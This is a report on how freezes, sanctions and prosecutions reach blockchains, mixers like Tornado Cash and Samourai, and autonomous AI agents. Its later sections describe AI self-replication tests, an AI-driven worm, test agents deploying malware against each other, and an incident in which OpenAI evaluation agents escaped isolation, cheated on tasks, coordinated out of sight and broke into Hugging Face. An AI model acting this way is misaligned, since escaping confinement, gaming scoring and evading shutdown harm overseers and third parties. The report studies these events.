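In November 2025, Bybit's security lab used an AI tool to search the source code of 166 blockchains for functions that block an address, and its researchers then checked the results by hand. They found such functions in 16 chains, about a tenth, and judged that another 19 could add them with small changes.

Five of the 16, including BNB Chain, had a blacklist written into their software. Ten, including Sui, let each validator load a list from a settings file, and one kept its list in a smart contract.

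Bybit has reason to present freezing as normal and useful. It had lost about $1.5 billion nine months earlier, and would have recovered far more of it if Ethereum had been able to freeze the thieves' addresses. It also holds customers' deposits on many of the chains it surveyed. Its interest does not make the count wrong, and anyone can check the code of the 16 chains.

The survey's count is a poor measure of what a network can do in an emergency. Arbitrum froze money without a freezing function, as Ethereum did in 2016, while a settings file has no effect until enough validators put the same address in it. The survey also gives a tiny chain the same weight as Bitcoin, and it omits the tokens on each chain, although stablecoin issuers have frozen far more money than validators have. *Cardano’s CIP-0113 Adds Freeze and Seizure Controls to Tokens* (Jones, 2026) reports that Cardano gained a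 token standard in October 2026 that lets issuers freeze and seize tokens without any change to the chain, which may widen the gap between issuers and validators.

### When nobody acted

The Bybit thieves mostly used THORChain, a network of around a hundred validators that swaps coins between blockchains, to turn their ether into bitcoin. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed North Korea and appealed to private companies for help. Bybit's chief executive estimated in early March that 72 percent of the stolen ether, worth about $900 million, had gone through THORChain.

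Votes from three of the network's validators were enough to suspend trading in ether, but other validators reversed the decision within minutes. One of the main developers resigned in protest. Supporters of the reversal argued that a network which blocks one user can be made to block anyone.

THORChain's validators could have stopped the swaps. A month earlier, they had suspended its lending service when debts of about $200 million threatened to ruin the network. The stolen ether did not threaten the network, and the validators earned fees on every swap. On BNB Chain, by contrast, the attacker was about to sell a large amount of the coin in which the validators held their savings.

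By early November the Binance thieves had also swapped 80 percent of their stolen SOL, Solana's currency, for bitcoin through THORChain so that nobody could freeze the funds, according to a headline from 品傳媒.

Outsiders have even fewer ways to stop some contracts. In October 2025 Google's security researchers described hackers, some working for North Korea, who store malicious code in smart contracts on public blockchains. Programs on infected websites or computers then fetch it. A blockchain has no hosting company that could take the files offline after a complaint, as the host of an ordinary web server soon would.

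Most of the methods in this section fail against such a contract. It holds no money, so an issuer has nothing to freeze. Reading from a blockchain doesn't require a transaction, so block producers have nothing to exclude. The hackers hold the only upgrade key and use it to replace the code for a small fee. Halting the chain would stop them from updating the code, but every node would still have a copy that anyone could read.

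The weak point is the infected programs' connection to the chain. They often read it through companies that run nodes for others, and those companies can refuse the requests. Google contacted several of them, and some acted quickly while others did not respond.

### Are the successes a biased sample?

The known cases probably overrepresent successful freezes. A network that recovers stolen money announces it, and newspapers report it. When validators ignore a request, or a thief gets away before anybody has considered a freeze, there may be nothing to report. THORChain's refusal is well known only because the theft was so large and the vote was public.

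Validators and key holders froze up to 65 percent of the roughly $1.1 billion taken in the BNB Chain, Cetus and KelpDAO thefts. Adding a single case, the Bybit theft, lowers the share to 29 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of how often freezes succeed, because nobody has a full list of attempts.

Thieves have learned that stablecoins are now the easiest stolen assets to freeze, so careful ones swap them for ether or bitcoin as soon as they can. A thief can swap a few million dollars within minutes but would struggle to swap a billion that quickly, because few buyers can absorb so much at once. Issuers may therefore be most effective at freezing funds from the largest thefts, which also get the most attention.

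The more serious bias is that nearly every freeze here took money from a thief to return it to his victims. The people who decided on the freezes often had money or a reputation at stake in the recovery. A government that wants to stop a popular mixer or market can't count on them having that incentive. The closest case is Circle's freeze of the Tornado Cash addresses, which involved only $75,000 and a company that US authorities could easily punish.

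None of these cases shows a government making validators give up something they wanted to keep. BNB Chain's validators acted at the request of Binance and the chain's team, and Sui's acted at the request of Cetus. The English court succeeded against Oasis by ordering a handful of identifiable people to act, and they had no reason to protect a thief.

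## The court record: what the law could reach

An English court could make Oasis move a thief's collateral because the company's key holders were identifiable people who could carry out the court's order. The US Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash included contracts that nobody controlled, and six users of the mixer sued, arguing that the law did not authorize sanctions on such contracts. Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have also had to decide whether a group of token holders can be a defendant, and whether programmers are responsible for what strangers do with their software.

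### The Treasury's case

The Treasury relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The court therefore had to decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation, whether its contracts were property, and whether it had an interest in them. On 17 August 2023 Judge Robert Pitman ruled for the Treasury on all three points.

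In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order* (2023), Judge Pitman agreed with the Treasury that the mixer was run by an organisation. He counted its founders, developers and DAO, which voted on new features, as that organisation because they had advertised jobs, kept a fund to pay contributors and decided how relayers would earn money. The users had argued that the mixer was software that ran by itself, and that many holders of the TORN token never intended to vote. Pitman accepted the Treasury's reply that a company is still an organisation when some shareholders skip its meetings.

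The Treasury's regulations define property with a long list of examples, including "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Pitman classed smart contracts as unilateral contracts, meaning offers that anyone can accept by doing a stated task, such as a reward for finding a lost dog. When the users compared a smart contract to a vending machine, which works without anyone's intervention, Pitman replied that buying from a vending machine also forms a contract.

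The DAO had a financial interest in the contracts. It received a fee in TORN when a user withdrew through a relayer, and almost 84 percent of transactions used relayers. The users argued that this connection was too remote, comparing the DAO to a power company that profits from hot weather but has no property interest in it. Pitman answered that the company does own its generating equipment, and he saw the contracts as the DAO's equipment. He also cited a case in which an appeals court let the Treasury block a charity's assets because Hamas stood to benefit from its fundraising.

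Most of Ethereum's large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions within two weeks of this ruling. A federal judge in Florida then rejected a similar challenge by Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal*.

Pitman had deferred heavily to the Treasury, asking only whether its decision was plainly inconsistent with its own regulations, which the Treasury had written very broadly. In June 2024, while the users' appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agencies that enforce them.

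### Why the Fifth Circuit disagreed

On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed Pitman's decision. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) wrote for the court that property must be capable of being owned. He based this on dictionaries from when Congress passed the law, and added that owners can normally keep others from using their property. Nobody can keep anyone from using Tornado Cash's pools, because the developers gave up control of them in 2020.

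The Treasury pointed to its own definition of property, but Willett found that it too covered only things with an owner. The items it listed, such as money, mortgages and patents, all belong to somebody, so thephrase "any other property" at the end of the list could cover only things of that kind.

Willett then rejected the idea that the pools were contracts, because a contract requires at least two parties. A mixer's operator can agree to take a customer's coins and send back others, but a user of an immutable pool has no one to make an agreement with. The vending machine comparison failed for the same reason, since a vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it. Willett argued that even if the developers had once made an offer to the public, they withdrew it when they made the code immutable.

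The pools were not services either, because a service involves human effort. Willett described them as tools that people use in providing a service.

The relayer fees also did not make the pools resemble a patent that earns royalties for its owner. The fees came from a separate contract, the relayer registry, which could still be changed, and they went to people who had locked up their TORN. The Treasury had not shown that any of those people were foreign.

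Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction, or whether it had an interest in the pools. Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the Treasury may still be able to sanction contracts that somebody can change. The original sanctions named 37 contracts, of which at least 20 were immutable, so up to 17 may have fallen outside the ruling.

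### Testing the argument

Willett's central point is strong, because a power to block a foreigner's property applies only when a foreigner owns something. Some of his supporting arguments are weaker.

The pools went on accepting deposits on the same terms after the developers gave up the key, which undercuts one argument, that the developers withdrew their offer by giving up control. If there was an offer at all, giving up the key made it permanent. It would have been enough to say that nobody was bound by the offer, because a user whose withdrawal fails has no one to sue for breach of contract.

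Willett also noted that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's hackers from withdrawing their money. But many sanctions leave their targets operating, so whether a target keeps operating is a poor guide to whether the law covers it. A foreign bank on the Treasury's list can stay open, and the listing works by keeping Americans and their business partners away from it. By that standard the Tornado Cash sanctions had a large effect, since Cristodaro and colleagues found that use fell sharply and stayed down.

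The Treasury's best reply is to challenge Willett's separation of the pools from the relayer registry. The registry earns money only because people use the pools, and most users encountered the two as parts of one service. If judges examine each contract separately, developers can put the profitable part of a project in a small contract that they control and leave the rest beyond the law's reach.

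The statute requires both property and an interest in it, so the fees alone could not bring the pools within the law. People can profit from something that isn't their property, as the owner of a kiosk beside a public beach does.

The reply better supports a narrower listing. The Treasury could have sanctioned the registry, the website and the people who ran them. Because 84 percent of transactions used relayers, that would have affected most users. Those users could have found relayers outside the registry or paid the network fee themselves, with some loss of privacy, so this would probably have had less effect than banning the pools.

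Another argument rests on the money in the pools, which is property even if the code is not. Willett wrote that nobody could control the deposited ether, but each depositor can withdraw her own share with her secret note. If North Korea's hackers made 30 of the 100 deposits in a pool, the Treasury could argue that every withdrawal involves property in which North Korea has an interest, because the contract keeps a single balance and doesn't record which coins came from whom.

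Such a ban would be hard to maintain. It would lose its basis once the hackers withdrew their share, and the Treasury might be unable to prove that any of their money remained in the mixer, because the mixer hides who has withdrawn.

### What the government gave up

The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to Pitman's court. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) quotes the department's public explanation, which referred to "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions on new technology.

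The Treasury then argued that the case was moot, meaning the judge had nothing left to decide. The users objected, according to DL News. They had good reason to want a judgment, since the Treasury can reverse its own decisions. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the Treasury's filing had emphasised the limits of the appeal ruling, including that it left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation. That emphasis would have helped the Treasury prepare a second, narrower listing.

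On 28 April 2025 Pitman ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

No other appeals court has settled the question. Coin Center and the government jointly asked to end the Florida case, and the court there dismissed it in July 2025, the law firm Foley & Lardner reports. The Fifth Circuit's decision binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a future administration could list an immutable contract again and defend the listing in a court elsewhere. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* therefore calls the ruling's formal effect narrow.

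The government delisted the mixer but kept its sanctions on Roman Semenov, one of the mixer's three founders. OFAC (2025) stated in the delisting notice that his property remained blocked.

### Suing an organisation that has no legal form

A California court had already considered whether a DAO can be sued. People used the bZx protocol, a set of smart contracts, to bet on token prices with borrowed money. US law requires businesses that offer such trades to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the company behind bZx had not done so. In August 2021 the company's founders transferred control of the protocol to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC, they told supporters that this would make the project safe from regulators.

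In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The DAO had no office to receive legal papers, so the CFTC sent them through a help box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its forum. Judge William Orrick also had the CFTC serve the founders, who still held tokens. He then found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, according to cryptonewz's (2023) report on Pitman's ruling. This category lets people sue a club that never registered as a company.

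Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, and in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment. He fined the DAO $643,542, permanently banned it from trading and from registering with the CFTC, and ordered it to take down its website. The order also covered the companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name, so the CFTC did not need the DAO's cooperation to close the site.

The judgment could not remove the contracts from Ethereum, so anyone who knew how to call them directly presumably still could. The DAO had kept the power to change its contracts, so its members could have voted to disable them. To force such a vote, the CFTC would have had to find enough token holders and bring them before a court.

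The protocol also had little business left to stop. In November 2021 a hacker had tricked a bZx developer into exposing his keys and stolen about $55 million, so low use after the judgment is weak evidence that the court caused it. The case probably matters more as a warning to token holders elsewhere. The CFTC argued that everyone who votes with tokens is a member of the association and may be personally liable for its debts. Creditors of North Korea made a similar claim against Arbitrum's DAO in 2026, calling it a partnership. But the CFTC won by default, which makes the judgment a weak precedent because no defendant tested the argument.

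### Pertsev and Storm: authors of a contract that kept running

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's developers, in August 2022, two days after the US sanctions. In May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and the court released him with an electronic tag in February 2025 to prepare his case.

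Pertsev argued that he could not control what people did with the mixer. The Dutch judges answered that he and his colleagues had designed it that way. In their view, the mixer itself concealed the origin of the money, and a developer who wanted to be able to act against abuse should have built in the means to do so. The Fifth Circuit treated immutability as the reason the Treasury could not sanction the code, while the Dutch court treated it as a choice the developers had to answer for. The rulings are compatible because the US case concerned the status of the code and the Dutch case concerned a person's conduct before and after he gave up control. A developer who gives up the keys may therefore protect the contract from US sanctions but make his own defence in a Dutch court harder.

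US prosecutors charged Semenov and the third founder, Roman Storm, in August 2023. Only Storm has stood trial. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that sides with developers, summarises both sides' arguments. Prosecutors said that the mixer had processed over $1 billion in criminal proceeds and earned the founders more than $12 million. They also said that the founders kept running and promoting it although they knew that thieves were using it. Storm's lawyers replied that users never handed their money to him, that he had no agreement with any criminal, and that he could not control the contracts.

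On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on conspiracy to launder money or conspiracy to violate sanctions, each of which carries up to 20 years. A deadlock requires only one dissenting juror, so it is weak evidence of how a second jury would decide.

The conviction may not last. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him in September 2025, arguing that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. DeFi Education Fund quotes her as saying that the stability of the verdict was "very much in play". In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him in October on the two undecided charges. The court has since moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, and his acquittal motion is still pending.

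Neither arrest stopped the contracts. Use fell sharply after Pertsev's arrest, but the sanctions had begun the same week. Storm's arrest had no comparable effect on deposits. Tornado Cash recorded its highest monthly number of deposits in July 2026, when Storm had been convicted and was awaiting a retrial.

### Samourai and Bitcoin Fog: operators of a service

Roman Sterlingov's mixer, Bitcoin Fog, was custodial, so someone had to hold customers' bitcoin and pay them back, minus a small percentage. The service ran from 2011 until 2021 and handled about 1.2 million bitcoin. US agents arrested Sterlingov at Los Angeles airport in 2021. He denied running it, but a jury in Washington convicted him of money laundering in March 2024, and the judge sentenced him to 12 and a half years. An appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026.

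Samourai Wallet is a harder case because its operators never held customers' coins. Its mixing service, Whirlpool, combined payments from several users into one Bitcoin transaction. If five users each put in 0.05 bitcoin and each received 0.05 at a new address, an observer could not tell which incoming payment matched which outgoing one. The operators could not steal the coins because each user signed only after checking that her own would come back to her. But users still relied on Samourai's server to connect them and assemble the transaction.

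In April 2024 US agents arrested Keonne Rodriguez, one of Samourai's two founders, and Portuguese police arrested the other, William Lonergan Hill. Authorities in Iceland seized the servers the same day, and Samourai's mixer, Whirlpool, stopped. Both men later pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a money-transmitting business that handled criminal proceeds. In November 2025 a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. Samourai's code was public, and anonymous developers have since released a copy with its own coordinating server, though like any copied mixer it still has to attract users.

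| Software | What the operator did | Prison sentence | After the arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Fog | Held customers' coins and paid them out | 12 years 6 months | The service ended |
| Samourai's Whirlpool | Ran a server that assembled transactions | 5 years and 4 years | Stopped; others released a copy |
| Tornado Cash pools | Nothing that the contracts needed | 5 years 4 months for Pertsev; none yet for Storm | Kept running |

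Whether the authorities could stop the software depended on whether someone had to keep doing something for it to work. Police could end Samourai's Whirlpool in a day because it needed a server, whereas the Tornado Cash pools needed only Ethereum. Lawyers for developers usually emphasise custody, meaning whether the operator ever held other people's money, but custody is a poor predictor of whether software stops. Samourai's founders had no more power to spend their users' coins than Storm did.

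Three services are far too few to show a general pattern, and prosecutors chose them. But they fit the evidence from darknet markets, where police could close any site whose server they found. They also suggest that prosecuting the developer of an immutable contract serves mainly to punish him and warn others.

The warning's effect is difficult to measure, because nobody can count the mixers that programmers decided not to write. It may also influence how developers design mixers. Railgun began screening deposits nine months after Pertsev's arrest, and Privacy Pools launched with screening built in. Their developers may have wanted to avoid arrest, or they may have wanted to win back customers whose exchanges refused money from Tornado Cash.

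### Developers' liability in late 2026

The main unsettled question in US law is whether someone can "transmit" money that he never controls. Federal law makes it a crime to run a money-transmitting business without the required licence or registration, or to transmit money known to come from a crime. In 2019 guidance, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, treated people who accept customers' money and pass it on as money transmitters, but not people who supply anonymising software. Before Storm's trial, Failla ruled that the criminal law does not require control of the money.

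The two positions conflicted in the Samourai case. Before charging the founders, prosecutors asked FinCEN staff for their view. The staff said that, under the agency's guidance, Samourai probably did not count as a money transmitter because it never took custody of coins. Prosecutors brought the charges anyway. The founders pleaded guilty, so no appeals court ruled on the disagreement.

The Justice Department has since narrowed its policy. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, instructed prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to regulate the cryptocurrency industry, a change that Foley & Lardner finds consistent with the Fifth Circuit's ruling. He also told them not to pursue mixers for what their users did. Prosecutors dropped part of one charge against Storm but took him to trial three months later. Two weeks after the jury convicted Storm on one charge, another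 senior official said that the department would not bring new charges of that kind against developers of truly decentralised software who have no control over users' assets. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry Storm on the other two charges. The policy gives developers limited protection, since a later administration can withdraw it and defendants generally can't enforce it in court.

FinCEN has also withdrawn a rule it proposed in October 2023, which would have required banks and exchanges to report transactions they suspected of involving a foreign mixer. The rule would have put no duties on developers or contracts, but it could still have deterred people from using an immutable mixer.

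Congress has considered a firmer rule. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would provide that developers who cannot control users' money are not money transmitters. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025 as part of a larger cryptocurrency bill. The Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act would add a similar limit to the criminal law that prosecutors used against Storm and Samourai.

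Such protection would help defendants against a charge of unlicensed money transmission, the only charge to which Samourai's founders pleaded guilty. It would help Storm much less, because the charges at his retrial, conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions, do not depend on whether he was a money transmitter. On those charges, a jury has to decide what he knew and agreed to, and prosecutors can use his messages and his decisions about the website and the relayers as evidence. The law would still treat a developer who publishes a contract and has no further involvement very differently from one who stays to run the business around it.

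## AI agents on the same networks: field observation, interviews and tests

Some programmers now release AI agents on permissionless networks and tell users that nobody, not even the programmers, can control the agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools that let it browse websites, run code, post messages or make payments. An agent with a private key can hold and spend cryptocurrency without a bank account or proof of identity.

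A wallet alone doesn't make an agent hard to stop, because the agent still runs on computers that somebody rents and can stop paying for. Far fewer agents also pay for their own computing, and evidence about those is scarce.

### Truth Terminal: a wallet without independence

The artist Andy Ayrey created the AI agent Truth Terminal as performance art. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that it began posting on Twitter (now X) on 17 June 2024. It attracted followers with absurd and provocative posts, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Fans then launched a token called GOAT, whose total value peaked at $1 billion in December 2024, and the agent's wallet came to hold tokens worth millions of dollars.

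These sums are weak evidence of whether an agent can support itself financially, because Andreessen paid only once and the tokens were valuable only while speculators wanted them. Truth Terminal's creator, Ayrey, could also presumably have stopped it at any time in its first six months. He instead considered putting its assets into a charitable trust, with trustees to guide its development. Hu and colleagues point out that this kind of oversight depends on the creator's goodwill, and that anyone can launch an agent without it.

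### Keys that even the deployer can't read

An agent's followers have to trust the person who runs it, since that person can usually read its private key and take its money. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer's processor that is meant to solve this problem. A program inside it can generate a private key that neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read. The chip can also issue a signed proof of which program is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has replaced it. If the program has no function for releasing the key, even the person who deployed the agent can't sign on its behalf.

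The developers of an agent called tee_hee_he generated the passwords for its X account and the key to its Ethereum wallet inside an enclave. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), no developer could act as the agent during the run, but a timed release allowed recovery afterwards.

An enclave protects the key, but the machine's owner can still unplug the machine. If the key exists nowhere else, the money it controls is lost too. Developers can also keep some control from the start. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his system could let a single person, a group of signers or a DAO approve updates to an agent, which is much the same power as holding a contract's upgrade key.

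### Spore.fun: agents that paid for their own computing

Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong and the team behind the computing network Phala, required its agents to pay for their computing or stop running. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies the experiment from its launch on 25 December 2024, using blockchain records, the first agent's posts and interviews with two developers.

Each agent issued its own token on the Solana blockchain and promoted it on X. It ran in an enclave on Phala's network and paid the rent from its own funds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the software created "children", new agents with slightly altered settings. If the token did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the software shut the agent down and moved any remaining money to a common fund.

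The first agent produced two others, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead. The original was still running after 144 days, with $114,072 in its wallet. The deaths are weak evidence that such agents can't support themselves, because the rules required agents to be popular as well as solvent. An agent with enough money for another year of computing would still have died if too few people wanted its token.

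The agents were also less independent than the project's slogan suggests ("AI must be created only by AI"). Traders using automated programs bought most of the new tokens in the same block as their launch and wiped out the first generation of launches. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to keep the experiment going. They could also shut down any agent with a kill switch.

X was another weak point because the agents needed an audience to sell tokens, and X could limit or suspend their accounts. It also required a verified phone number from anyone using its developer tools. From January to April 2025, the first agent posted 17,214 times, and 94 percent of these posts were replies to other people, so a ban would have cut it off from its main source of buyers.

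Outsiders could influence the agents without access to their keys. The agents stored messages they received and drew on them in later posts, so people could get an agent to use an insult by repeating it often enough. Adam and Eve, two child agents with identical code, responded in opposite ways when a developer proposed letting the public help design their offspring. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate conversation histories and to chance. Reading an agent's code is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

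A more recent example is Sovra, an AI cartoonist that criticises large technology companies. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* claims that Sovra "earns for its survival" and improves itself with help from people and other AI systems. EigenCloud is promoting its own platform, so this is weak evidence without a record of Sovra's income, costs and how long it has run. Because people contribute to Sovra, it is also hard to tell how well it would do without them.

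### Why people build agents they can't control

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited them by writing to known developers and asking for referrals, and most were developers, founders or managers at companies in the field. The researchers also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference, with speakers including Vitalik Buterin. The study is therefore a good guide to builders' reasons, but not to what users, investors who lost money or the police think of these agents.

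The main motive was distrust of people. Investors in a new token worry that its creator will sell his whole holding and disappear, and one interviewee said buyers feel safer if an agent holds the keys. Others wanted to protect an organisation's money from corrupt insiders, or to have a program carry out members' decisions at any hour without waiting for someone to sign. Several also valued the public ledger, where anyone can check whether an agent has spent money as promised.

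But language models make mistakes, and strangers can manipulate them. If developers are locked out of an agent so that dishonest ones can't interfere, honest ones can't correct it. A kill switch would solve this, but users would then have to trust whoever holds it. Hu and colleagues see this as the central dilemma of such agents. One interviewee added that even after somebody shuts an agent down, it is hard to prove that no copy will start up again.

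Responsibility for an agent's actions is just as unclear. Hu and colleagues list the original developer, the people whose machines host the agent, and the token holders as possible defendants, and consider that there may be no defendant at all. An agent can't go to prison, and one interviewee doubted that punishment or reward could mean anything to it. Developers connected responsibility with control. One said his team had not launched a certain token but kept the agent behind it running, so "legally we remain responsible for whatever it does".

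The paper describes agents in enclaves as unstoppable by design, but its interviews suggest that this is not yet true of most agents. A developer at a gaming studio agreed that it would be hard to stop an agent whose entire logic was in smart contracts without pausing the whole network. But he said most agents today fail when someone cuts off their data or their connection to outside services. Another interviewee noted that the AI models are not on the blockchain and that agents do much of their work on ordinary platforms such as X.

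### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues offer a more precise way to judge an agent's independence. In April 2026 they described four levels, each of which removes one way to stop it:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools, on a sponsor's money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its accounts | Truth Terminal, as far as is known |
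| 2 | Earn enough to pay for its own operation | The host shuts down its server | Spore.fun's first agent, possibly; Sovra, by its promoter's account |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other computers | Takedowns that outpace new copies | None clearly shown |
| 4 | Change its methods and code when conditions change | No single company or government | None |

The examples are a judgement based on the evidence above. Spore.fun's agents had children, but they fall short of level 3 because reproducing made them no harder to shut down. Parents and children all ran on Phala's network and under the same developers' kill switch.

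Level 2 begins at the break-even point, when an agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C

*C* includes the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers, blockchain fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They cite an operating cost of about a dollar an hour for one inexpensive model. Running that model nonstop for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of those earnings for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so the comparison only illustrates how easily an agent with income could lose money.

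An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money if its income is irregular. Suppose an agent spends $30 a day and earns $350 every tenth day. Its income averages $35 a day, which is more than it spends, but if it starts with $200 it runs out on the seventh day, before its first payment. For an agent on a blockchain, bankruptcy may be temporary. Hu and Fangting point out that the agent would freeze, and that anyone could revive it years later by sending it money.

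An agent that starts with enough money can also keep running for a long time without breaking even. At a dollar an hour, the $114,072 in the Spore.fun agent's wallet would pay for 13 years of computing with no further income, if the balance kept its value. The break-even condition therefore matters less for an agent with a rich sponsor or one lucky token sale.

Qu and colleagues consider fully independent agents a near-term possibility but accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. In a 2025 test on freelance projects, one of the best agents completed only 2.5 percent to a professional standard. That score is now out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. To earn a living, though, an agent also has to find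 customers, get paid and keep its costs below its fees.

Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, since few people will build a profitable agent and give up the profits. A developer who shares the wallet can stop the agent's copies from spreading by withdrawing the money.

### Can models copy themselves?

To reach level 3, an agent has to get a new computer, move itself there and keep running. Many agents use a model that stays on the servers of a company such as OpenAI, so they copy only their instructions, memory and keys, and the company can still cut off every copy. An agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can copy the model too.

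Recent tests have mostly looked at agents that break into computers instead of renting them. The research group Palisade found that leading models' success rate at copying themselves this way rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year, according to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*. In Palisade's demonstration, agents hacked remote computers and copied themselves across national borders. Real targets may be better defended than test targets, so the change over the year is probably more informative than the final score.

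Live in the Future also reports that, over the same period, Anthropic removed self-replication from the triggers for its highest safety measures and OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic. The timing alone doesn't explain why either company made the change.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another, built around an AI agent. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on flaws chosen in advance, so people could halt them by fixing those flaws. An agent can look for different weaknesses on each machine. This one ran open-weight models on the computers it took over, so it needed neither a wallet nor an AI company's permission. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American.

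Self-spreading agents still fail often. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which the full attack succeeded about 37 percent of the time, a rate he considers high enough to be worrying (Clark 2026, *Import AI 467*). If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is about 75 percent, so an agent that can keep trying may spread despite failing most of the time.

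For an AI agent, staying online seems harder than making a first copy of itself. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's findings, reports that agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. The assessment concerned agents inside the companies, where staff can inspect the computers. An agent on rented or stolen machines abroad would be harder to find, but it would also have to pay for its own computing or keep breaking into new machines.

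These tests measure ability, but an agent that can copy itself may never do so. Anthropic tested behaviour by giving three copies of the same Claude model conflicting goals for a shared software project. The agents used self-replicating malware against each other, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic had designed the experiment to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use. The agents had not been built to spread, which suggests that a government looking only for malicious developers would miss some cases.

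### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The best-documented case of agents persisting with something nobody had asked them to do occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case did not involve a blockchain or an agent with its own money.

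Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents had already found ways to get the right answers by cheating, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would check how they got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's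 version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The two companies' accounts and METR's give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board, but they let the evaluation continue |
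| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected system, which erases the board; agents start a new one the same day |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of some Hugging Face servers |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs end at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and blocks the evaluation entirely |
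| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the models involved and locked away their files |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June. It also explains that the managers who handled an outage in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although another team had seen agents using one in May. OpenAI could have stopped the agents on any of the 68 days between the first note and the alert of 19 July, because they depended on its computers throughout.

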